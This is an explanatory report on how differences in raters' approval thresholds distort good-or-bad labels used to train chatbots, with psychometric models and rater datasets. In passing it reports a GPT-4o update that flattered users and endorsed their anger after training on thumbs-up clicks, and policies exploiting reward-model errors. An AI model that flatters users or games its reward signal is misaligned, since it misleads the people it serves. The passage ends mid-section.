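# Differences in raters' thresholds when people label language model responses good or bad

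## What a good-or-bad label records

Companies that build chatbots ask people to judge the chatbots' responses, then use the judgments to train the next version. In the simplest arrangement, a person reads one response and marks it good or bad. The label depends on how good the response is and on how good a response has to be for that person to approve it, which varies from person to person. A "bad" label is therefore stronger evidence of a poor response when it comes from a lenient rater than when it comes from a strict one, but training that uses only the labels treats the two as equal.

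Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard way of turning such judgments into behaviour. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further on example answers. Human judgments enter at the next stage. The developers fit a reward model to them: usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single number, the score of a response. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. Finally the developers adjust the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the score, they look for the policy π that maximises

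E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy tends to exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty limits this exploitation but doesn't correct the scores. If the reward model gives high scores to the kinds of responses that lenient raters happened to label, training makes those responses more common.

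### One response or two

Absolute feedback is a judgment of one response on its own. It can be a score, say from 1 to 7, or a label of good or bad, which is the main concern of this report. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

Much absolute feedback comes from users. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update trained with these clicks as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April 2025. In the company's early assessment, several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

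In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would attach a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to a message. Giving that prediction substantial weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 28% in a live test, but too much weight also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users attach the heart to about one message in a thousand, and every other message counts as a zero in the training data. A zero can therefore mean that the user disliked the response, found it fine, or never thought of reacting.

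Paid annotators also give absolute feedback, following written instructions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had annotators answer set questions about responses from Meta's social chat characters. The questions always included whether the response refused a request without cause and whether it repeated a stock pattern. The annotators also ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. The team built its main reward from the rankings and gave user reactions a supporting role, because the reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

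A third source is the pass/fail check against a narrow standard. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators whether single AI-generated videos passed on points such as physical plausibility. When five annotators labelled the same material with both pass/fail judgments and pairwise comparisons, they agreed on 77% of the pass/fail judgments and 55% of the comparisons. Pass/fail agreement was still higher after correcting for chance (Fleiss's κ of 0.49 against 0.35). This is evidence that people can find it easier to agree on whether a video meets a concrete standard than on which of two similar videos is better. The result is weaker evidence about general questions like "was this response good?", where each rater sets their own standard.

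The other attraction of good-or-bad labels is cost. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that trains a model directly on desirable and undesirable responses, without pairing them. They argued that such data are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences. Their method matched or beat a leading comparison-based method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. But one of their tests split each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable example, so those labels came from comparisons and did not test any rater's own threshold for calling a response good.

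Neither absolute scoring nor pairwise comparison is better in every respect. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), raters giving absolute scores calibrate them differently and miss fine distinctions, while the number of comparisons grows quickly as responses are added, and the preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Their experiment used AI judges instead of people. Rewriting the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of comparative verdicts but only 9% of those from absolute scores. But in *MENLO* (2025), which tests AI judges on how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, the judges assigned more accurate scores when they saw two responses side by side.

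Comparisons also lack a zero point. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score would not change the comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are useless. Absolute feedback is supposed to supply that information, and it does so using each rater's own threshold for what counts as good.

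### The threshold model

Picture quality as a position on a line, with better responses further to the right. Each rater has a point on the line, the threshold. Responses well to the right of it nearly always win that rater's approval, and responses well to the left nearly always fail. Near the threshold the verdict could go either way. In symbols,

P(good) = σ(a(q − t))

where q is the latent quality of the response, t is the rater's threshold, a is the rater's discrimination, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When q equals t the chance of approval is 50%. With a = 1, a response one unit above the threshold wins approval 73% of the time, and a response two units above it 88%. With a = 3, a single unit is enough for 95%. A rater with a high t is severe, and one with a low t is lenient.

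One simple explanation for the curve is that the rater forms an impression of the response, equal to its quality plus random error, and labels the response good if the impression exceeds t. If the error follows a logistic distribution, this gives exactly the formula above. The parameter a is then the inverse of the error's spread, so low discrimination means a noisy impression. Psychometricians have long used closely related models, including the many-facet Rasch model, to model examiners.

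The formula depends only on the difference q − t, so adding 5 to every response's quality and every rater's threshold leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. This is harmless because the zero of the scale is a convention. The same ambiguity is serious when we have only one rater and one response. If the chance of approval is low, the response could be poor and the rater average, or the response could be average and the rater severe. We can't tell which from that rater's labels on that response, however many we collect.

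The Love reaction shows that a high t doesn't necessarily mean a rater is strict. If a typical message has q = 0 and a = 1, and Meta's users react to one message in a thousand, their threshold is about 6.9. That threshold partly reflects the effort of pressing the heart, which presumably also differs from user to user.

### Where raters draw the line and how well they see

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these two properties in anyone who sorts cases into two types. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an example from radiology. In 1949, L. H. Garland pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later traced part of this disagreement to different response biases, meaning that some doctors needed less evidence than others to call an image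 positive. Radiologists were then told to read all images with a liberal standard first, then reread the positives with a conservative one.

For response labels, suppose that an independent standard has already sorted the responses into good and bad. A hit is an approval of a good response. A false alarm is an approval of a bad one. The rater approves whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, which the theory calls the criterion. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve,

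d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The sensitivity d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between a rater's average impression of good responses and their average impression of bad ones. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages. A rater with a negative c leans towards approval, and one with a positive c leans towards rejection.

An example from Stanislaw and Todorov applies directly to rating responses. Impressions of bad responses average 0 and impressions of good ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater approves anything above 0.5. The rater therefore approves 93% of good responses (the hit rate) and 31% of bad ones (the false-alarm rate). We can add a strict rater, who tells good from bad equally well but approves only above 1.5, and an inattentive rater, who approves 62% of responses without reading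 them. Half of the responses are good.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | Approves overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 62% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Strict | 69% | 7% | 38% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Inattentive | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0 | −0.3 |

The lenient and strict raters are each right 81% of the time, so their accuracy doesn't show that the lenient rater approves far more responses. Comparing overall approval rates is more misleading, because the lenient rater, whose labels are useful, has the same rate as the inattentive rater, whose labels are worthless.

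Each description can be converted into the other. If good responses sit D units above bad ones on the quality line, with zero midway between them, and the rater's impressions have a spread of s, then d′ = D/s and c = t/s, so the threshold is t = D · c/d′. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this relation in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* by asking language models yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool was wise in a given situation. They fitted the same logistic curve as above, with a computed score for the evidence in place of q. Across the models whose thresholds they could estimate well, the fitted threshold had a correlation of 0.999 with c/d′. Two releases of one Mistral model, identical in size, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

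The sensitivity measure d′ is free of response bias only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, which can be checked with graded ratings but not with good-or-bad labels alone. The criterion can also change with what the rater is told. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models judged whether texts came from a person or an AI, after a prompt that stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", and by 1.19 on average across all 72. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, though in 28 comparisons the change was too large to attribute to sampling error. If people behave similarly, an annotator who is told that most responses in a batch are poor will have a different threshold t than they would without that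 information.

### Four differences that look alike

Raters can disagree for reasons other than their thresholds. The next table gives the chance that each of five hypothetical raters approves a poor response (q = −2), a middling one (q = 0) and a good one (q = 2).

| Rater | Poor | Middling | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (a = 1, t = 0) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Higher threshold (t = 1) | 5% | 27% | 73% | 35% |
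| Careless (a = 0.25) | 38% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Compressed scale | 12% | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Different view of quality | 12% | 88% | 50% | 50% |

A higher threshold shifts the whole curve to the right, so the rater approves every response less often but is still more likely to approve better responses than worse ones. Subtracting the right amount from the threshold t would make this rater's labels interchangeable with the reference rater's.

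Carelessness flattens the curve, and shifting t cannot restore the missing information. The cause may be a lack of opinion rather than laziness. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research into answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, known as "non-attitudes". The paper reports that inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two data sets of human feedback, so such answers do not always cancel out. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

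A rater with a compressed scale perceives the same differences as everyone else but reports them as smaller. Jin and Eckes (2022) place raters on a continuum, from those who crowd their scores into the middle categories to those who favour the extremes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), for example, an AI annotator used only three of five available labels over fifty judgments, while one human annotator used four and another used all five. The pattern was systematic rather than careless.

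With good-or-bad labels that distinction mostly disappears. Suppose a rater's private score is b + s · q, where b is a constant offset and s the slope, and the rater approves when the score, give or take some noise, clears a pass mark k. If α measures how little noise there is, then

P(good) = σ(α(b + s·q − k)) = σ(αs(q − (k − b)/s))

This is the threshold model again, with a = αs and t = (k − b)/s. The compressed rater in the table has s = 0.5, b = 0, k = 1 and α = 1, so the rater appears to have half the usual discrimination and a threshold of 2. Someone who saw only the labels would think this rater was both strict and careless. A researcher needs scores with more than two levels to recognise a compressed scale.

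The last rater in the table has an ordinary threshold and ordinary discrimination but a different idea of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as practical. Each annotator can be consistent, so repeating questions to catch careless raters will not reveal the difference. Users and developers can also differ in what they consider good. Han and colleagues found that their Love model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal even when it is the right response.

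The order in which raters rank responses by approval can show whether they differ in more than their thresholds. If raters share one quality line and a is above zero, every rater is more likely to approve a better response, whatever their threshold. Two raters who reliably rank the same responses in opposite orders must therefore be judging different things. This test only works if the raters have labelled enough of the same responses. If a rater dislikes long answers and has only received long ones, their labels can't be distinguished from a strict rater's.

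### Two raters and two responses

Differences in threshold would do little harm if every rater judged every response. The trouble comes when who rates is tangled up with what they rate. Take response A, with q = 0.5, and response B, with q = 0, so that A is better. The lenient rater has t = −1, the strict rater t = 1, and both have a = 1. The chances of approval are:

| | Response A (q = 0.5) | Response B (q = 0) |
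|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater (t = −1) | 82% | 73% |
| Strict rater (t = 1) | 38% | 27% |
| Average of both | 60% | 50% |

Each rater approves A more often than B. If both raters judge both responses, the average approval rates are 60% for A and 50% for B, which ranks them correctly. But if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, A's approval rate is 38% and B's is 73%, so B looks much better even though it is the worse response.

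Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. A thousand strict raters on A and a thousand lenient raters on B would give precise estimates of the two rates, 38% and 73%. Under this assignment, A would get the higher rate only if it were more than 2 units better than B, which is the distance between the two thresholds, and it is only half a unit better.

Turning the labels into pairs afterwards keeps the error. Lian and colleagues build training pairs by treating every video that passed as better than every video that failed, including videos made from different prompts. This is sound if all annotators apply the same threshold, which is more plausible with their narrow criteria than with a general thumbs-up. With the lopsided assignment here, the same rule would put B above A in about 82% of the pairs it produced.

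Normally, only the user who receives a chatbot's response can give it a thumbs up or down. The ratings therefore lack the overlap between raters that psychometricians call linking and use to place raters on a common scale. If strict users also tend to ask different questions from lenient ones, the reward model can learn the difference between the users as a difference between the responses. When a single rater compares two responses, the rater's threshold applies equally to both and cancels out.

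## How far raters' thresholds differ in practice

Several public data sets record who gave each rating, so we can measure how far people differ when they judge chatbot responses or online comments. In the largest such data set on chatbot responses, a fairly strict rater and a fairly lenient one are about 20 points apart on a 100-point scale. Some of that gap may come from raters making mistakes, holding different values or judging different material, rather than from different thresholds.

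### The spread between raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 68,371 scores from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, or about 45 scores per person. Each participant held about six conversations with chatbots on topics they chose. In each one, they wrote an opening prompt, read up to four responses from different language models, and rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to keep participants from anchoring on their earlier scores. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good.

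In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used the scores of 1,394 participants to estimate how differently they used the slider. Raj first trained a reward model on the participants' pooled preferences, then fitted an offset and a slope for each rater to convert the reward model's score into that rater's own. The offsets had a standard deviation of about 10.8 points (variance 115.7), so two raters picked at random would differ by about 12 points, on average, in their baseline for responses that the reward model scores equally. Individual scores scattered around the fitted values with a standard deviation of 23.5 points.

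To translate this into good-or-bad labels, suppose that every rater approves whatever they score above the same pass mark, and that scores follow a normal curve. If the average rater would score a response exactly at the mark, a rater whose offset is one standard deviation above average would approve it 68% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below average would approve it 32% of the time. In the threshold model with a = 1, these two raters have thresholds of about −0.74 and 0.74. The lenient and strict raters in the earlier example, at −1 and 1, are further apart, but about one PRISM rater in eleven would be at least as strict as the strict one.

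Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring thresholds directly in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They asked 17,280 people in the United States each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-level scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment, and all five chose the same level for only 15% of comments.

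The team then used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores each comment between 0 and 1 for how likely people are to find it toxic. When Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Setting a separate cut-off on Perspective's scale for each person raised the classifier's accuracy by 86% on average, while setting one for each demographic group raised it by 22%. These cut-offs are similar to t, but they apply to Perspective's score instead of quality. The 86% figure is less certain than the 22% figure because 20 ratings are few for fitting a personal cut-off. Someone who would flag 30% of comments in the long run could easily flag anywhere from 2 to 10 of 20.

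Experts and the public can also differ. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After the team discarded 19 raters for low-quality work, the remaining 104 rated a third of the conversations unsafe on average. In-house safety experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe that most of the crowd had rated safe, while the reverse happened for only 4%. Random errors would probably not be so one-sided. Either the experts needed less evidence of danger, or they were applying a policy that the crowd didn't share.

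How the team combined answers can also magnify small differences between raters. The team counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If the answers were independent, a rater who says yes to each question 2% of the time would call 28% of conversations unsafe, and one who says yes 4% of the time would call 48% unsafe. Real answers are surely correlated, which would narrow the gap.

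In *PluriHarms*, a newer data set of harm ratings, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 annotators in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave annotators an example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100) and told them to place everything else according to their own values. The team then had GPT-4.1 predict each annotator's ratings of 50 prompts. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average when it had seen that person's ratings of the other 100 prompts, and by 25.4 when it had seen the group's mean ratings instead. Annotators therefore differed in ways that were consistent across prompts.

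All four data sets lean towards contested material. Kirk and colleagues steered many conversations towards values and controversy, Kumar and colleagues favoured comments that people disagreed about, Aroyo and colleagues used provocations, and Li and colleagues concentrated on moderately harmful prompts. This increases disagreement without necessarily changing anyone's threshold. A lenient and a strict rater will agree about a response that is far above or far below both their thresholds, so the same people would agree more often on everyday requests.

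### Separating thresholds from noise and values

Having raters label the same items helps to separate differences in their thresholds from differences in their values. To measure a rater's noise, the same person should ideally also judge the same item twice. The four designs meet these needs to different degrees.

| Data set | Shared items | Can it separate threshold from noise? | Can it separate threshold from differing values? |
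|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Few, since participants wrote their own prompts | Partly, with about 45 scores per person and some accidental repeats | Hardly |
| PluriHarms | All 150 prompts | Mostly, though no prompt appears twice | Partly, by comparing raters' orderings |
| DICES-350 | All 350 conversations | Mostly, though no conversation appears twice | Partly, by comparing which conversations and risks raters flag |
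| Toxic comments | 20 comments within each group of five raters | Well for large groups of people, poorly for one person | Hardly for one person |

PluriHarms and DICES-350 have the strongest designs for measuring thresholds because all annotators within each dataset rated the same items. If an annotator's ratings scatter by 25 points around their usual standard, the average of 150 ratings is still accurate to about 2 points. A gap of 15 points between two annotators' averages is therefore very unlikely to come from noise, and it can't come from differences in the prompts. Departures from an annotator's own average are harder to interpret. A surprisingly low rating for one prompt, for example, could be a slip or reflect a sincere view about that subject.

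*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) offers a way to set aside habits of scale use, such as favouring the extremes. It tests whether a rater tends to give worse violations higher scores and whether those scores distinguish between levels of severity. A rater who passes both tests but flags more often than others probably has a different threshold rather than noisy judgment. Sliders don't remove habits of scale use. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) found that people who repeatedly reported their own health on sliders differed in which parts of the line they favoured.

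An annotator who rates everything exactly 15 points higher than another annotator may think all of it is more harmful, or may use bigger numbers for the same opinion. The worked examples at the ends of the PluriHarms scale make the second explanation less likely, but the ratings alone cannot rule it out.

Quality checks can also remove real differences in thresholds. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The second rule excludes people who click without reading, but it would also exclude a careful rater whose threshold is so extreme that they find all 350 conversations safe. Aroyo and colleagues write that separating sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

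Raters in PRISM overlapped much less in what they rated. Participants wrote their own prompts, and after the opening turn they continued with whichever model they had rated highest, so the mix of models also depended on the rater. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are less comparable between people than rankings would be. They found clusters of near-identical prompts from different people, such as one asking whether God exists, which included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Ratings still differed within such clusters.

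Raj's offsets rely on the reward model to make up for the missing overlap, which it can do only partly. It was trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. These show which answer to a question about abortion people liked better, but not whether the answers about abortion were better than the answers about recipes. Someone who asks questions that chatbots handle badly could therefore get the offset of a strict rater. One of Raj's own checks suggests that part of the offset comes from the conversation rather than the rater. Giving each rater their own offset and slope cut prediction error by 8.6% when the test scores came from random points in the data, but by 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations. The offsets are still useful evidence that raters differ, but the 10.8-point figure may overstate how much of the difference persists when raters change topics.

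PRISM contains some accidental repeats, which show how noisy a single score can be. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs in which the same person had rated very similar prompts and responses. In about 20% of the pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello" three times, received the same greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. No prompt appeared twice in PluriHarms, so the team compared closely related prompts. When the team judged two prompts equivalent in meaning, 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

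Inconsistent raters can also be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between how inconsistent a PluriHarms annotator was and how harmful they rated the prompts on average. Part of this correlation could arise because a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Whatever the cause, removing inconsistent raters from these data also makes the remaining panel stricter.

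### What predicts a rater's threshold

If age, religion or politics determined raters' thresholds, developers could correct for those thresholds without knowing anything else about a rater. Large studies find differences between groups. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic changed the odds that a rater would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other characteristics constant. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis of harm ratings.

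| Characteristic | Odds of flagging a toxic comment | Harm ratings in PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (against not important) | 1.84 times as high | No significant effect |
| LGBTQ+ (against not) | 1.64 times as high | No significant effect of sexual orientation |
| Experience of online abuse | 1.48 times as high for past targets | Higher |
| Advanced degree (against high school) | 1.37 times as high | Lower with more education |
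| Gender | No significant difference | Lower for men |
| Politics | 0.90 times as high for independents as for liberals | Lower for liberals |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means that if 30% of other people would flag a comment, about 41% of LGBTQ+ people would. This corresponds to a shift of 0.5 in the threshold model with a = 1. Kumar and colleagues suggest that frequent targets of abuse may recognise attacks that others miss. If so, LGBTQ+ people may differ from others in what they see in a comment as well as in how much toxicity they tolerate.

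The columns conflict on several rows, most clearly on education. One possible reason is that the tasks differ, since an insult on Twitter and a dangerous request to a chatbot raise different concerns. Another is that the PluriHarms results are less reliable than they look. The 15,000 ratings come from only 100 people, and the model behind the table's last column allowed for differences between prompts but not for differences between annotators that their traits don't explain. It therefore treated each person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about that person's group, which makes traits appear more statistically significant than they are.

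Other results suggest that demographics explain very little. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts accounted for 27.3%. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English were related to the PRISM offsets and slopes. After Raj corrected for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained statistically significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

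These percentages have different denominators. The 2.3% is a share of all the variation in ratings, most of which comes from prompts and noise. If stable differences between annotators made up a fifth of that variation, the measured traits would explain about a ninth of those differences. That would be little more than chance, since ten random traits would explain about a tenth of the differences among 100 people. Raj's 1.8% is more informative because it is a share of the differences between raters. Noise in the estimated offsets is not a good explanation for why it is so small, since with 45 scores, sampling error accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the fitted offsets.

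A group difference can be easy to detect and still be of little use for predicting individuals. If PRISM had equal numbers of men and women, 1.8% of the variance would correspond to a gap of about three points between their average offsets. With nearly 1,400 people, a gap of that size is very unlikely to arise by chance. But individual offsets have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so the two groups overlap heavily. If we drew one man and one woman at random and guessed that the one from the stricter group was stricter, we would be right 58% of the time. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' results, in which personal cut-offs improved accuracy much more than group cut-offs did.

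Small differences between groups can still affect average ratings, because a panel drawn entirely from one group will reproduce that group's standard however many people it includes. Group differences can also distort comparisons between topics, because groups talk to chatbots about different things. In PRISM, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

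A rater's traits may also matter for some subjects and not others. Li and colleagues found that race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed how strongly the risk of harm to children raised a person's ratings. The effects were small, but they are differences in what people care about, which shifting a single threshold t could not reproduce.

Survey research has reached a similar conclusion about how people space their scores. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked whether people treat the steps of a rating scale as equal, so that going from 3 to 4 means as much as going from 8 to 9. Most people came close to doing so, and the departures were mostly idiosyncratic and unrelated to respondents' observable characteristics. This supports the view that habits of scale use belong to individuals, but it is not direct evidence about thresholds. Two people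 can both space their scores evenly while one scores everything higher, and Kaiser and Lepinteur treat such differences as a separate problem.

### Changes within one rater

A single rater's threshold may also change, for example becoming stricter after two hours of labelling or after several excellent responses in a row. There is little evidence on how fatigue affects chatbot ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions shift what raters prefer, and that averaging ratings does not remove the shift when many raters work under the same conditions. They present this as a hypothesis and note that the available data usually lack the information needed to test it, such as time on task, breaks, and what the rater had seen before.

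Raj's analysis of PRISM suggests that most of a rater's personal standard lasted through a task that took 70 minutes on average. Correcting for each rater's offset and slope, fitted to earlier scores, reduced the error in predicting later scores by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% when the scores were split at random. This test would miss a drift common to all raters, because that would raise the error with and without the correction. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting don't establish drift, since a rater with a fixed threshold and very noisy judgment could also produce them.

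Researchers often design their studies to limit the influence of order and recent examples, which is sensible but leaves the size of these effects unknown. Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's number for this reason, and Kumar and colleagues showed comments in random order. In Kumar and colleagues' study, people who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of flagging a new comment compared with people who had not, perhaps because they had become used to worse. This hints that exposure matters, but it compares different people rather than the same person before and after exposure. Participants also reported their past experience after rating the comments, so the comments may have affected their answers.

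The clearest evidence that a person's standard moves comes from research on teaching robots and other learning agents. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people's numerical feedback on an agent's behaviour depended on how the agent was behaving overall at the time. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people in that study watched agents that followed preset good, average or bad policies, and the researchers tracked how the feedback changed. Trainers may praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then criticise the same action once the agent can do better.

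The 2017 paper built this into a learning method called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total expected if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage is positive when the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. As the agent improves, V rises, and an action that once had a positive advantage can later have a negative one. COACH accounts for this change when it learns. The paper describes using COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

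If people judge chatbots in the same way, their threshold t follows the average quality of the model they are used to. For example, a rater with a = 1 would have a 62% chance of approving a response with q = 0.5 when the model's average quality is 0, but only a 27% chance after the average rises to 1.5. The overall approval rate would stay near 50% however much the model improved, so a developer who watched only that rate would see no progress.

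People who train robots know they are teaching and may raise or lower their standards on purpose. Paid annotators who judge isolated responses may not know which version of a model they are seeing, so their thresholds could move less. Regular chatbot users are more like the trainers because they see the same system improve over months. If their thresholds rise as it improves, their thumbs-up clicks from different periods would not be comparable. For example, if thresholds follow the model's average quality, a response of quality 1 from a model that averages 0 would win approval 73% of the time, while a response of quality 2.5 from a later model that averages 2 would win approval only 62% of the time.

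## Psychometric models that separate severity from quality

To compare thumbs-up clicks from different raters, we need to estimate each rater's threshold independently of which responses that rater saw. Exam boards have the same problem with essay markers. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, John Michael Linacre writes that F. Y. Edgeworth found in 1890 that examiners' leniency varied about half as much as candidates' ability. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, now estimate leniency and ability from the same set of scores.

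### The Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for questions that people get either right or wrong:

log(P / (1 − P)) = B − D

P is the chance that a person of ability B correctly answers a question of difficulty D. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, measured in logits. To apply the model to feedback, we replace the person with a response and the question with a rater. The right side becomes q − t, which gives the threshold model with a = 1 for every rater.

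In this model, the comparison between two responses does not depend on the rater. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that this property, called specific objectivity, follows from subtracting the rater's threshold from the response's quality. In the earlier example, with responses A (q = 0.5) and B (q = 0), the lenient rater's odds of approval are 4.5 to 1 for A and 2.7 to 1 for B. The strict rater's are 0.61 to 1 and 0.37 to 1. A's odds are 1.65 times B's for both raters because the threshold cancels.

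We can also compare two raters without knowing the quality of anything they judged. Take the responses that both raters labelled and keep only those on which they disagreed. For a lenient rater L and a strict rater S,

P(L approves, S rejects) / P(L rejects, S approves) = e^(t_S − t_L)

The ratio does not depend on response quality. With thresholds of −1 and 1 it is 7.4, so the lenient rater is the one who approves in about 88% of the disagreements, whether the responses are mostly excellent or mostly poor. The logarithm of the observed ratio therefore estimates the distance between the two thresholds. This calculation needs only responses that both raters labeled, whereas the basic signal detection calculation needed an independent standard for which responses were good.

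The model achieves this by ignoring which raters approved a response. Once we know who judged it and what their thresholds are, the number of approvals contains all the information the ratings give about its quality. The estimate of q is 0 whether our lenient rater approves and our strict rater rejects or the reverse, even though the first outcome is 7.4 times as likely. Ignoring who approved makes sense if both raters are equally careful, but not if one of them is clicking at random.

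### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) extends this approach to scores with more than two levels and to several influences, or facets, at once. If a rater scores a response on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, the model is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the chance that the response receives level k, and P_(k−1) is the chance that it receives the level below. δ is the criterion's difficulty, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving from level k−1 to level k. The formula compares only neighbouring levels, so a seven-point scale has six thresholds.

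Suppose a scale has three levels, "poor", "fair" and "good", with thresholds at −1 and 1, and δ is zero. A rater of average severity (ρ = 0) would label a response with q = 0.5 as "poor" 12% of the time, "fair" 55% and "good" 33%. A more severe rater (ρ = 1) would label the same response "poor" 33% of the time, "fair" 55% and "good" 12%.

Thomas Eckes's chapter on language exams in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) shows why averaging each rater's scores is not enough to measure severity. Eckes analysed essay scores from 18 trained raters in a test of German. Raters 10 and 14 had almost the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 10 had marked weaker essays. The model estimated their severities at −1.02 and 1.83, and the scores they would give an average essay at 3.94 and 3.15. Across all 18 raters, severity ranged over 4.64 logits, about a third of the range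 in the examinees' proficiency.

Raters can also differ in how they space the levels. One version of the model gives each rater j their own thresholds by replacing τ_k with τ_jk. In the three-level example, a rater of average severity with thresholds at −1 and 1 gives an average response (q = 0) the middle level 58% of the time. If the thresholds are at −3 and 3, this rises to 91%. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds to detect this preference for the middle of the scale, known as centrality.

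Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires a lot of data. The Council of Europe chapter cites Linacre's rule of thumb that stable estimates need at least 10 ratings at each level. For one rater on a seven-point scale, that means at least 70 ratings, and more if the rater seldom uses some levels. Participants in PRISM, a large data set of chatbot ratings, gave only about 45 scores each.

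### Good-or-bad labels as a special case

A good-or-bad label has two levels and therefore one threshold. The many-facet formula becomes

log(P(good) / P(bad)) = q − (δ + ρ + τ)

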